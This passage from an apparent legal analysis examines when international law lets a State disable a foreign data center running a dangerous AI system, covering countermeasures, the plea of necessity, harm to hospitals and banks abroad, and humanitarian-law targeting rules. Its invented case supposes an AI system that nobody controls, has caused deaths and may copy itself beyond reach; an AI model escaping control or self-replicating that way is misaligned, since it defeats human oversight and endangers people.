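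The bank is in the weakest position. It resembles the companies in the Commission's example that go bankrupt when a trade agreement is suspended. As under self-defense, the bank's home State could complain on its own behalf only if it could identify an obligation that the acting State owed it and broke. Losing 40 percent of card payments for two days would be a serious disruption, but the only clear basis for counting it in this test is the Commission's remark that the position of other States may be considered. A very long failure might be different, because the commentary on Article 50 cites the rule that no people may be deprived of its means of subsistence, which could become relevant if people could no longer buy food.

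*Corn Products* may help the investor less than one would expect, although it is the reason the investor seems to have the best claim. Investment treaties normally require a State to protect foreign investments on its own territory, and Mexico had taxed a business in Mexico. When a State disables a data center in another State, the investor might sue the host State for failing to protect its investment, but it would usually have no treaty claim against the State that disabled it.

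The result changes if the acting State orders a foreign-owned cloud company on its own territory to suspend the 400 servers remotely. The company's parent may have treaty rights against the acting State, and under *Corn Products* the host State's wrongdoing would not excuse breaching them. *Revisiting the availability of countermeasures in investment arbitration* sets out the same argument, that investors with direct rights are outsiders to the dispute between the States. An acting State that chose the least harmful method could therefore face a compensation claim it would have avoided by breaking into the servers from abroad.

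### Suspending, deleting and destroying

Article 49 also requires a State, as far as possible, to choose countermeasures that let it resume performing the obligations it has suspended. The Commission explained that a State with several lawful and effective options should pick one that allows this. The duty is not absolute, because some effects cannot be undone. Dias adds that the State need not choose the most reversible method, provided the one it chooses is reversible.

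Article 49 mainly requires that the legal relationship between the two States be reversible. A State that wipes the AI system's servers can resume respecting the host State's sovereignty the next day, even though the files are gone. Read literally, the article may therefore be of little help to a hospital that has lost its data. But the Commission warned that irreparable damage to the wrongdoing State could amount to punishment. Tribunals would probably also be suspicious of a State that deleted other tenants' files when it could have suspended the machines.

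In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore did not decide whether it was also irreversible.

Suspending the 400 servers meets this requirement because the operator can restart them. Destroying the building with a missile would not, and the strike is already excluded as a countermeasure because it is a use of force. Deleting the AI model is harder to assess because the host State may call it the destruction of valuable property, while the acting State may fear that a suspended system will start again. A reasonable compromise would be to stop the system and keep an encrypted copy offline, which the acting State could return if the host State agreed to run it safely.

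The acting State must also end the countermeasure once the host State has stopped the wrong and made reparation. Services may return long after the power does, as they did in Daejeon. The adviser should therefore include the expected restart time when assessing proportionality, and the acting State should give the operator any technical details it needs to restore the other tenants' services.

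## Necessity and the essential interests of other States

A State can sometimes plead necessity when a countermeasure would be out of proportion to the injury it has suffered. In the variation with the 20-minute power failure, cutting power to the whole data center was probably out of proportion in this way. Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, the adviser assesses the danger ahead rather than the injury already suffered. If the acting State has good evidence that the system is about to black out a region for days, the small size of the first failure no longer matters. But Article 25 also limits how badly the takedown may affect other States, including blameless ones, and that limit is the main protection for uninvolved users abroad.

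### The conditions in Article 25

The acting State has to meet six conditions:

| Condition | What the acting State must show | A likely difficulty with a shared data center |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | It is protecting something of fundamental importance to the State, its people or the international community | Calling something "critical infrastructure" does not settle the matter |
| Grave and imminent peril | The evidence available at the time establishes a serious danger | Experts disagree about what the AI system will do next |
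| Only way | No lawful alternative would work, even an expensive one | The host State or the cloud company could suspend the servers |
| No serious impairment | The takedown does not seriously impair an essential interest of certain other States or of the international community | Hospitals, banks and payment companies use the site |
| No contribution | The acting State did not substantially help to cause the danger | The AI system came from the acting State's own laboratory |
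| No exclusion | The obligation it breaches leaves room for the plea | The obligation belongs to IHL, which States wrote for emergencies |

The United Nations volume reprints the Commission's commentary on these conditions and extracts from the main decisions. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that a State must meet all the conditions and is not the sole judge of whether it has.

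The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent once the evidence shows that it is certain and inevitable. Arimatsu and Schmitt infer that a State with reliable intelligence about a serious cyber operation may act early if it will not get another chance to prevent the operation. This reasoning could cover an AI system that is about to copy itself beyond anyone's reach. It gives much less support to a State that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project, because that State would struggle to show that a model still in training was certain to cause a catastrophe.

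The "only way" requirement is also strict. A State cannot plead necessity if it has a lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient, and the alternatives include working with other States or through international organizations. A majority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that the endangered State could not plead necessity if another State offered lawful help. A minority would have considered only what the endangered State could do by itself. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that if several methods are about equally likely to work, the plea covers only the one that does the least harm to other States. So if suspending the 400 servers would stop the AI system about as reliably as cutting the power, the plea does not cover the power cut.

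A State's contribution to the danger defeats the plea of necessity only if it is substantial. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller 2017) reports that the *Tallinn Manual* experts did not think a State's failure to protect its own networks was enough by itself. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann 2023) suggests that new norms requiring States to keep their networks reasonably secure could affect how a court judges contribution. A State whose own military built the AI system and let it escape would probably lose the plea. If a private company in the acting State built it, the host State could argue that the acting State's lax regulation was a substantial contribution, and that argument might succeed.

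The last condition prevents a State from pleading necessity to excuse an attack that IHL forbids. Lawyers also disagree about whether necessity can excuse force at all, so the examples below assume the takedown does not amount to force.

### Which services are essential

The Commission did not define an essential interest, because what is essential depends on the circumstances. Arimatsu and Schmitt give the example of a port, which may be essential to a country that imports most of its food and medicine by sea but not to one that brings them in by road.

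*Plea of necessity* collects statements by eight governments on the subject. It is an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated center in Estonia that sponsored the *Tallinn Manual*. The Netherlands gave the clearest list of essential interests in 2019, saying that the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system certainly qualify. Germany suggested in 2021 that a government could judge whether an interest is essential either by how much the country relies on the threatened infrastructure or by the type of harm. Under the second approach, protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always essential, whatever the attacker targets. But Germany also warned against assuming too quickly that an interest is essential.

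France refers to a "vital interest" without giving examples. Norway, Sweden, Japan and Switzerland also accept that the plea can apply to cyber operations but do not list any services. The Czech Republic does not list any either in its 2024 statement, the newest in the collection, but it agrees with the Netherlands and Germany that the damage need not be physical.

The Dutch examples do not include health care, but it would be hard to exclude. Schaller reports that in 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that health care, communications, energy, transport and water were critical. Only some of the five added banking. Schaller expects China and Russia to have different preferences.

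Most of these governments were explaining what they might act to protect. But Article 25 also uses "essential interest" for what a takedown must not seriously impair. If the Netherlands disabled a foreign data center to save its own banks, it could hardly deny that another country's banking system was essential too. An adviser should therefore check the acting State's public statements before arguing that a service abroad is unimportant.

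Even if a service is essential, an outage may not impair it seriously. There is no agreed measure of seriousness. The *Tallinn Manual* describes a grave peril as one that would destroy an interest or leave it largely dysfunctional, and the Netherlands excludes mere inconvenience. Both descriptions concern the danger to the acting State, but it would be odd to use a very different standard for the harm that State causes to others. If the affected State could itself plead necessity when threatened with the same outage, the adviser should treat the impairment as serious.

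On that approach, 12 hospitals that switch to working backups have not suffered a serious impairment. The neighboring State's loss of 40 percent of its card payments for two days is a closer case. It is a nuisance where most people carry cash or a second card, but it could be much worse where shops have stopped taking cash. If the outage lasted three weeks, the acting State would have great difficulty denying that the impairment was serious.

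### Whether a third State's losses count

The impairment condition in Article 25 protects the international community and any State "towards which the obligation exists". The host State clearly qualifies if the takedown violates its sovereignty. The neighboring State may not, because disrupting a payment service hosted abroad does not obviously breach any obligation owed to it.

On this wording, the neighboring State has no claim of its own, and its losses do not prevent the acting State from pleading necessity against the host State. Its two weeks without card payments would have no bearing on the plea, even if they were the worst effect of the takedown.

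Other versions of the rule would protect a State that suffers a loss without any breach of its rights. CCDCOE writes in its summary that the action must not seriously impair the essential interests of "any other State", and cites Article 25, although the article is narrower. Arimatsu and Schmitt also refer to "other States", and the Czech Republic refers to "another State". The Dutch statement uses both the broader and the narrower wording, a few paragraphs apart. The broader wording may be loose paraphrase, since none of the quoted government statements discusses a State that suffers such a loss.

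There is a reasonable case for the narrow version. Necessity is a defense to a claim, and a State with no claim usually has no say in whether another State's claim succeeds. The drafting history also supports this version. The Commission's first draft protected only the State owed the obligation. By 2001 the Commission had added other States owed the obligation and the international community, but not every other affected State, though it could have.

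But the narrow version can produce strange results. If the takedown also disables a single unimportant server in the neighboring State, and this breaches that State's sovereignty, the neighbor becomes a State owed an obligation. Its failed payments then count, even though the server has nothing to do with them. The commentary also supports a broader approach, because it requires the acting State's interest to outweigh "all other considerations".

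The neighboring State might instead rely on the interests of the international community, but one country's payment problems are unlikely to be enough. The argument would be stronger if the operation shut down foreign infrastructure that carries communications for a larger region, which is Schaller's example, or a data center like Amazon's in Virginia, where a fault in 2025 affected some users in every region of the world. Even then, the acting State could reply that many minor losses in separate countries did not amount to a serious loss for the community as a whole.

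A cautious adviser would count the neighboring State's losses. A court might ignore them if it applied the condition as worded, but the acting State cannot rely on that because at least two governments have described the condition more broadly.

### How patients and customers count

Article 25 does not mention individual users, so a patient in one of the 12 hospitals counts because the patient's State has an interest in the health of its people. The commentary expressly includes the interests of a State's people among those that may be essential. But the State has to raise the point, and the harm to its people has to be serious enough to impair an interest of the State.

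Paragraph 17 of the commentary calls for a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, "whether these are individual or collective". "Individual" more likely refers to a single State's interests, as opposed to those of the international community, because the rest of the paragraph is about States and that community. Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* quotes an earlier report by James Crawford, the Commission's special rapporteur, which uses "individual interests" for those of the States complaining of a breach. A lawyer for the patients could still argue that "individual" refers to people, a reading that might help users more directly.

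The same total loss can therefore be decisive or irrelevant, depending on where the users live. Suppose a takedown costs users $120 million. If the loss falls evenly on 60 countries, each loses $2 million, and probably none suffers a serious impairment. If it all falls on one small country whose banks depend on the data center, the plea may fail. The inventory's breakdown by nationality therefore matters more here than its total.

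Distress, a separate excuse in Article 24 of the ILC Articles, comes closer than necessity to counting the people harmed. It allows an official to breach an obligation if there is no other reasonable way to save the official's own life or the lives of people in the official's care. The usual example is a pilot who enters foreign airspace in an emergency. The excuse fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, for instance by endangering more lives than it may save. Distress does not cover more general emergencies, where the official has no special relationship with the people in danger, and the Commission left those to necessity. A government protecting its whole population from an AI system therefore could not normally plead distress. Patients abroad who rely on the data center would not get the benefit of having their lives weighed against the lives saved.

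### A fixed ceiling or a balance

Suppose an AI system is about to cut off electricity to millions of people for two weeks, and only a takedown of the whole data center will stop it. Nobody will die in the takedown, but the host State's banking system will stop working for ten days. The host State has done all it can to stop the AI system and has failed.

According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, the plea of necessity fails if the act would seriously impair another State's essential interest, even if the danger facing the acting State is far greater than the harm it would cause. If the impairment would be less than serious, they see no need for a separate comparison, because a grave threat to an essential interest always outweighs it. In doubtful cases, they would assume that the impairment is serious.

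The commentary suggests a balance when it restates the condition to mean that the acting State's interest must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), an arbitral tribunal also said that the interest sacrificed must be evidently less important than the one protected. If this were the whole test, the acting State would have a good argument, since two weeks without electricity for millions of people would probably be worse than ten days without banking.

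The fixed ceiling fits the wording of Article 25 better, because the condition does not make the permitted impairment depend on the size of the peril. It also protects States that may have done nothing wrong from a State judging in its own favor. Arimatsu and Schmitt would allow serious harm to another State's essential interests only if that State's own wrongful conduct justified countermeasures or self-defense.

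However, a fixed ceiling is hard to defend when the danger is enormous. Few governments would let a large part of their population die to spare another country's banks, and they may ignore a rule that requires it. The acting State could accept the ceiling and argue more narrowly that the takedown did not impair the host State's interests overall, because the AI system would have brought down the host State's banks anyway. No court has considered this argument. It is plausible for a system that nobody controls, but the acting State would need good evidence that the host State was in danger too.

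An adviser should plan around a fixed ceiling on harm and keep the balancing of interests as a fallback. If the adviser relies on balancing first, the acting State may lose its defense because of harm it knew about and judged worthwhile.

### What governments and tribunals have accepted

The precedent that looks most like a takedown is Britain's bombing of the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*. In March 1967, the ship ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, the government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification and stressed only the extreme danger and the failure of those remedies. No government protested.

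As with a rogue AI system, nobody had intended the danger, and Britain destroyed foreign property outside its territory to end it. But the incident offers little guidance on impairment of other States' essential interests, because the tanker was already a wreck and no essential service, such as a hospital, depended on it. Sloane also doubts that the silence of other governments shows much about the law. They soon concluded a treaty on oil spills, which suggests that they preferred agreed rules to letting each coastal State decide for itself.

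In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the dams it had promised to build threatened its environment. The International Court of Justice noted that the Commission had included grave ecological danger among the situations that might justify a plea of necessity. But it found that Hungary had not sufficiently established the dangers in 1989 and that they were not imminent. Hungary could also have dealt with them without abandoning the work, and negotiations that might have changed the project were already under way. Hungary had also helped to bring the situation about. The commentary cites the judgment as authority for taking the other State's competing interests into account, but the Court rejected Hungary's plea on other grounds.

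The Court considered necessity again in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. It was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only way for Israel to protect itself from the danger it had cited. Similarly, a State that pleads necessity for a takedown has to justify the method it chose, not just show that it had to do something about the AI system.

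The opinion may also help some users. Some of the human rights and humanitarian treaties in that case already allowed States to restrict or suspend certain rights in emergencies. The Court left open whether a State could still plead necessity to excuse a breach of such treaties. If it cannot, an acting State that owes human rights obligations to patients abroad would have to rely on the treaty's own exceptions.

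The only decision among these that accepted the plea came from Argentina's financial crisis, which began around 2000. Foreign energy companies sued over the measures Argentina took in response, under its 1991 investment treaty with the United States. Three arbitral tribunals looked at the same crisis and did not agree:

| Case | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | Plea rejected | Argentina had other options, and its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis |
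| *LG&E* (2006) | Plea accepted for December 2001 to April 2003 | Economic and financial interests can be essential, and Argentina met the other conditions |
| *Sempra* (2007) | Plea rejected | The crisis was severe but did not threaten the State's existence, and Argentina had contributed to it |

*LG&E* supports the plea less strongly than the table suggests. The tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty. It said that Article 25 supported its conclusion but would not by itself have established Argentina's defense. A State that disables a data center will often have no such clause.

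These awards also offer little guidance on impairment. The *CMS* tribunal did not think that Argentina's measures had affected an essential interest of the international community, and it deferred the question of the other State's interests to its discussion of the treaty. Losses to a few energy companies could hardly have impaired an essential interest of the United States. None of the three tribunals had to decide a case comparable to a takedown that stops a small country's main payment company.

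The awards give more guidance on what a State owes after it invokes necessity. In *LG&E*, Argentina had to resume its obligations as soon as it had recovered some stability. In *CMS*, the tribunal rejected the plea but said that it should still consider the crisis when it set compensation, so an acting State may pay less even if its plea fails. If the plea succeeds, the State may still owe compensation for the material loss it causes, because Article 27 of the ILC Articles leaves that question open.

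The plea did not fail in any of these decisions solely because of the harm to other States, so the adviser has no decided case that shows where serious impairment begins.

### Whether States should use the plea against cyber threats

Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that necessity is often a more defensible basis than self-defense or countermeasures for responding to a serious cyber operation. The plea does not require a wrongdoer, an armed attack or physical harm, so it can cover an attack on the financial system that destroys nothing.

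Lahmann expects the plea of necessity to be particularly useful to smaller States that cannot trace attacks quickly, and gives a hypothetical example from Norway. Malware is about to burst a major gas pipeline at the start of winter. Norwegian specialists trace it to a server near Moscow that they could destroy remotely, but they cannot find out who owns it. Norway does not need to know whether Russia is responsible to plead necessity.

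A government pleading necessity does need some idea of what else the server does. If the server also holds a hospital's records or controls part of a city's water supply, destroying it might seriously impair an essential interest of Russia. The plea doesn't require the government to attribute the attack, but a government that knows too little to do so may also know too little about the server's other users. In an emergency, the government could argue that it made a reasonable assessment on the evidence available, especially if it disconnected the server briefly instead of destroying it.

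Schaller is more worried about abuse, because a State that pleads necessity may violate the rights of States that have done nothing wrong. Cyber incidents unfold quickly and their sources are hard to identify, so a mistaken or dishonest plea could easily escalate a dispute. Germany abused the plea in 1914, when it cited necessity to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. Lahmann notes that, while the Commission was drafting Article 25, one government objected that it would be "open to very serious abuse".

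Sloane questions whether Article 25 reflected existing law. In the older cases, States claimed necessity to preserve their own existence. In 1912, for example, an arbitral tribunal refused to excuse the Ottoman Empire for paying a war debt to Russia late, because paying on time would not have endangered the empire's existence. Sloane thinks Article 25 would probably have excused the delay, since the empire's finances were desperate and Russia could easily wait for the interest.

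Sloane also finds the modern authorities circular. In 1997, the International Court of Justice declared necessity part of customary law, citing only the Commission's draft. The Commission cited that judgment in 2001 to support Article 25, and the Court then relied on Article 25 in its 2004 opinion.

The impairment condition has even less support in the older cases. Sloane finds none in which anyone weighed one State's essential interests against another's, and traces the idea to criminal law, where some countries excuse a crime that was the lesser of two evils. National courts can check whether a defendant chose the lesser evil, but often no international court is available to do the same for States. Schaller also doubts the condition and notes that the *Tallinn Manual* leaves it out of its rule on necessity but includes it in the commentary. Schaller thinks this uncertainty makes it easier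 for a State to act without properly considering the harm to others.

If an acting State uses this scholarship to argue that the older cases are the true source of the law, and that the impairment condition therefore does not bind it, it must also accept the threshold in those cases and show that the AI system threatens its very existence. A regional power failure would fall well short of that threshold. The State can't rely on Article 25's broad idea of an essential interest without also accepting the impairment condition that the Commission attached to it.

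There is also less reason to doubt the condition now than when Schaller wrote in 2017. France and the Netherlands included a version of it in their 2019 statements, the Czech Republic did so in 2024, and Japan accepts the requirements of Article 25 as a whole. These statements concern hypothetical cases, and governments may be less careful in a real emergency. Still, a State that ignored the condition would be relying on a version of the plea that these governments have not endorsed.

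Schaller would like States to agree on procedures for cyber emergencies of this kind. The treaty that followed the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill is a possible model, although governments negotiated it only after oil had covered a coastline.

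## Humanitarian law and the rule against excessive civilian harm

In an armed conflict, a takedown must comply with IHL whatever defense the acting State has under the other three tests. IHL forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, but that rule matters only if the target itself is lawful. The adviser therefore first asks whether the data center is a military objective. If it isn't, the acting State may not attack it, however much good the attack would do.

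### Which data centers are military objectives

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

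A commercial data center can meet the first condition through its current use or its purpose, meaning how the enemy intends to use it. In Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt say that storing military intelligence, supporting operational planning and running military AI clearly qualify. Storing personnel files on park rangers would not qualify. A contract between the cloud company and an army isn't enough, because the particular site has to serve the army's operations.

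The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, about an Amazon data center in Indiana whose chips helped build Claude, an AI model that American forces reportedly used to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos thought the site might be targetable if it was still training the model for military operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects, but not because of its past work.

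Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), a primer on these rules, adds that an attacker must judge each object separately and cannot declare a whole industry or network a target. At this stage, calling a data center "critical" does not affect whether it is a military objective. It is one if it meets both conditions, even if it serves a dozen hospitals, and is otherwise civilian, even if it serves only online shops.

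A data center does not become a military objective just because a dangerous AI system runs there. If the host State's cyber command uses the system against an enemy's forces, the servers probably qualify. In the invented case, nobody controls the system, so the site contributes nothing to military action, which the primer describes as the war-fighting and war-supporting activity of the enemy's forces. The building is therefore still civilian, even though the system has killed four people. A missile strike on it would violate IHL even if the law of self-defense allowed force and the strike would save many more people than it killed.

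The acting State could object that Article 52(2) does not specify whose military action counts, and that software attacking its electricity grid can do as much damage as an army. This reading stretches the definition a long way, since it would turn any sufficiently harmful malfunction into military action. The State would do better to look for evidence that the host State's forces intend to use the system, and that evidence must be good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that they will. The mere possibility of an army taking over the system one day is too speculative.

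Calling the strike a reprisal would rarely justify it. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop violating international humanitarian law (IHL). Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that this ban is customary law, but even without the ban, a reprisal requires an enemy State that violated IHL first.

On the prevailing view, attackers who are unsure whether a site is civilian must presume that it is. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, explains that this presumption is hard to apply to cloud computing because outsiders cannot see which data a building is processing at a given moment. In practice, the presumption should protect most commercial data centers unless the attacker has good intelligence about what runs inside.

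### Why preventing a disaster may not be a military advantage

A military advantage hinders the enemy's military operations or improves the attacker's own. According to the Just Security primer, political, economic and psychological gains do not count, and neither does general pressure on the enemy to give up. But in 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from a war between the two countries, treated effective pressure to end a war as an obvious military advantage. The primer rejects that reasoning because it makes the word "military" meaningless.

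Suppose two States are at war, and a civilian laboratory in one of them is about to lose control of a powerful AI model. Destroying the laboratory's data center might save people in both countries, but it would not weaken either army. The danger is a good reason to want the model stopped, but it does not make the data center a military objective. The data center could become one if the laboratory was preparing the model to plan missile attacks.

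The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most States. It includes objects that sustain the enemy's war effort economically, such as oil facilities whose exports pay for weapons. By the same logic, a data center might be targetable if the AI company that uses it supplies much of the enemy's tax revenue. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin report in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (2025) that most States reject this view, and that the expert groups that wrote manuals on naval, air and cyber warfare rejected it too. Critics object that nearly every business pays taxes. Supporters answer that the attacker must still show a definite advantage, which rules out attacks on income that the enemy could easily replace.

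Even the American definition does not reach an AI system that nobody controls and that earns nothing for the enemy.

### What the attacker weighs

Even if the data center qualifies as a military objective, Article 51(5)(b) forbids attacking it if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Rule 14 in the study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contains the same test.

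A commander has to make this comparison before the attack, on the information reasonably available. The law sets no ratio of deaths to advantage. How the dispute began is also irrelevant to the comparison, so the losses from the original power failure do not allow the acting State to cause more harm.

Klonowska and Schmitt argue in Just Security that if an army keeps its data at several sites, destroying one of them still offers a definite military advantage, but a small one that justifies little civilian harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* calls for assessing the advantage independently of any backups, but that remark concerns the definition of a military objective, where Klonowska and Schmitt also think backups make no difference. It would be odd to ignore backups when weighing the harm, since an army that switches to another site within minutes has lost very little.

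The adviser needs evidence that the army's backups work. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* reports that operators moved work to other zones and regions after the Gulf strikes. But two of Amazon's three UAE zones had failed within a day. If an army was relying on both, the attack on the second zone could therefore have given the attacker a much larger military advantage than the attack on the first.

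Backups also protect civilians, because patients are less likely to die if their hospital can switch to another site. An army probably has more money for backups than a clinic does, so an attack on a shared data center may inconvenience the army briefly but harm the clinic for weeks.

Destroying a site that runs AI may bring a larger advantage than destroying stored files, because specialized chips are harder to replace quickly. The advantage shrinks if the enemy has a copy of the model and enough chips elsewhere.

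### Civilian servers in a dual-use building

Suppose the host State's cyber command runs the AI system in the invented case, and disabling its 400 servers would give the acting State a definite military advantage. The building is then a dual-use object, with military and civilian users. Most lawyers treat the entire building as a military objective, even though 98 percent of its servers do civilian work. The Just Security primer favors a minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the part in military use and hit only that part.

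Governments also disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel say it does not, at least when the attacker cannot hit one part of the object without damaging the rest. The ICRC says it does, and Klonowska and Schmitt describe this view as widely accepted. They apply it to any servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian.

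Both sides would count the eight deaths expected from the missile strike, including those of staff, but only those who hold the ICRC's view would also count the destruction of the other 19,600 servers.

Harm to the data center's staff counts as civilian harm unless they take a direct part in the hostilities. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary might claim that employees do so when they refine AI models that identify military targets. A technician who maintains the cooling for 300 tenants would be a much less plausible target.

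Hathaway and colleagues criticize the American and Israeli view because it lets a commander ignore an object's civilian functions even when its military use is minimal. They argue that if fighters store weapons in one apartment, the attacker should count the loss of all the other homes in the building. They would also count civilians' loss of use, so the attacker would have to consider a hospital's loss of computing as well as the damage to its machines. Khan, a journalist and coauthor, took no part in the article's legal proposals.

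Part of the article's evidence comes from American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. In March 2017 the American-led coalition bombed a building near Raqqa, claiming that only the Islamic State group used it and that no civilians were harmed. Human Rights Watch documented at least 40 civilian deaths, and the coalition later admitted to 40. The case is better evidence that attackers can badly misjudge who is in a building than that the American rule is flawed, since those deaths should have counted under any interpretation. The article's example from the Jabalya refugee camp in Gaza is more relevant. Israel destroyed a residential block there while attacking a Hamas commander in tunnels below. If the buildings were part of the target, Israel had to count the residents' deaths but not the loss of their homes.

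The United States and Israel base their reply on the wording of the rule, which counts damage to "civilian objects". A building that is a military objective is by definition not a civilian object, and the treaty has no third category for shared buildings. There is also a practical concern that an army could shield its computers by renting space beside a hospital's. Buzatu, who does not defend the American position, agrees that lawyers can't disregard a data center's military work just because civilians use it too.

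Counting the civilian servers would not make the building immune. If it was being used to direct missile attacks on cities, the advantage of destroying it could outweigh heavy losses to the other tenants. The wording favors the American and Israeli reading, but that reading gives a building with one military server and thousands of civilian ones no more protection as property than a barracks. Hathaway and colleagues consider their own proposals the best reading of existing law, but concede that States disagree enough to need a clarification. An adviser should count the civilian servers unless the government has clearly adopted the American position.

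### When an outage counts as an attack

The rule against excessive harm applies only to attacks, which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A missile strike is plainly an attack, but it is less clear whether the term covers a remote operation that disables computers without damaging them.

In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for UNIDIR, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) counted 24 States that mention the meaning of "attack" in their published positions on cyber operations. Twelve do not insist on physical damage, six seem to require physical effects (Australia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), and six take no clear position.

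Israel accepts that a loss of functionality can matter if it is one step toward physical damage. In its example, an operation that cuts the power to a military airfield is an attack if the attacker expects an aircraft to crash as a result. New Zealand counts a loss of functionality equivalent to what a conventional attack would cause. Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean a permanent loss.

France goes much further and considers an operation an attack if the targeted equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Costa Rica takes a similar position. Japan gives the disabling of medical institutions as an example. Pakistan focuses on the data that critical infrastructure needs to function.

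The twelve States clearly outnumber the six, but most governments have not published a view. The ICRC is trying to change that. *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (Zhou, 2026) describes consultations that the ICRC has led with States, companies and others since 2024. They produced a first draft of guidance in April 2026, and a final version is due by the end of the year. In July the ICRC asked governments at a new United Nations forum on cyber issues to focus on operations that cause non-physical damage.

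The dispute does not affect the 48-hour power cut in the invented case, because the acting State expects two patients to die, and even the six stricter States treat an operation as an attack if deaths are foreseeable.

The definition of "attack" could determine whether IHL allows the acting State to suspend the 400 servers. If nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, States with a stricter definition would not call the suspension an attack. France probably would, because the servers stop providing their service. If the suspension is an attack and the AI system has no connection with anyone's armed forces, IHL would forbid it outright, because the servers are civilian objects. The interpretation that gives hospitals the most protection could therefore also prohibit the mildest way of stopping a dangerous AI system. The acting State's best answer is that IHL governs only operations associated with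 an armed conflict, and that the suspension is unrelated to any conflict.

Even when an operation is clearly an attack, lawyers disagree about whether the outages it causes count as civilian harm. A missile might destroy a data center's generators and leave a hospital's servers undamaged but without power. Klonowska and Schmitt consider it unsettled whether such a loss of functionality ever counts in the proportionality assessment. A patient's death caused by the outage counts, but the outage itself may not.

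### Whether data is an object

Governments disagree about whether erasing a city's digital tax records would destroy a civilian object, as burning paper ones would. Only 11 States have addressed the question, according to Biggio and Kastelic. Seven treat at least some data as an object, among them Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Israel and Denmark do not, and two States want further study.

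Israel and Denmark rely on the traditional idea that an object is something people can see and touch. They would still count the physical effects of erasing data, such as injury to a patient who receives the wrong treatment. The ICRC concedes that it is unresolved whether data is an object, but argues that essential civilian data should not lose its protection just because it has moved from paper to computers.

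Biggio and Kastelic illustrate this dispute and the one about outages with two data centers on the same power grid. One runs weapons and battle simulations for an army, and the other stores social security data. An attacker plans to send data-erasing malware into the grid's control system. In the first scenario, the attacker expects the power equipment at both sites to fail and start fires. In the second, it expects to erase data without causing physical damage.

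| Question | Restrictive interpretation | Expansive interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operation an attack if fires are expected? | Yes | Yes |
| What civilian harm counts in that case? | Damage to buildings, servers and networks | The same damage, plus the loss of civilian data and applications |
| Is it an attack if only data loss is expected? | No | Yes |
| What limits apply in that case? | A duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and any special protections | The full rules on targets, excessive harm and precautions |

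Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent about one limit in the last row. They first say that an operation short of an attack may target only military objectives, but in the second scenario they conclude that this rule would not apply on the restrictive interpretation. The first statement fits the treaty better, because Article 48 requires States to direct their "operations", not just attacks, only against military objectives. If the rule does apply, even a State that holds the restrictive view could not deliberately erase the social security data, though it would have fewer obligations to avoid erasing it by accident.

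If data counts as an object, military data can itself become a target, which is worse for its owner but may help the other tenants. Article 57(3) requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least, so the attacker may have to erase the army's files rather than destroy the building.

Hospital records may have more protection than other data. Zhou notes that States and experts have recognized in discussions that the special rules protecting certain objects and activities extend to the data they rely on. The parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical services, so an attacker should not assume that a hospital's records are lawful targets because the attacker's government refuses to call data an object.

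### Foreseeable indirect harm and mere inconvenience

Most people who depend on a data center are far from it, so nearly all the harm to them is indirect. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) calls on attackers to assess every reasonably foreseeable effect, including harm to people who rely on the infrastructure for essential services. In 2022, the United States and many other countries endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. The declaration commits their forces to take foreseeable indirect effects into account, but it does not create new law.

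The American military's *Law of War Manual* is more restrictive, as Hathaway and colleagues explain. It counts only immediate or direct harm that the attacker can foresee. It excludes remote consequences, such as the jobs lost when a tank factory closes, but counts the loss of power at a hospital connected to a bombed power plant. Deaths at a hospital that loses its patient records are a little more remote than that power loss, because staff may be able to work from paper. They are still much closer to the power loss than to the lost jobs, so an adviser should count the two expected deaths in the invented case.

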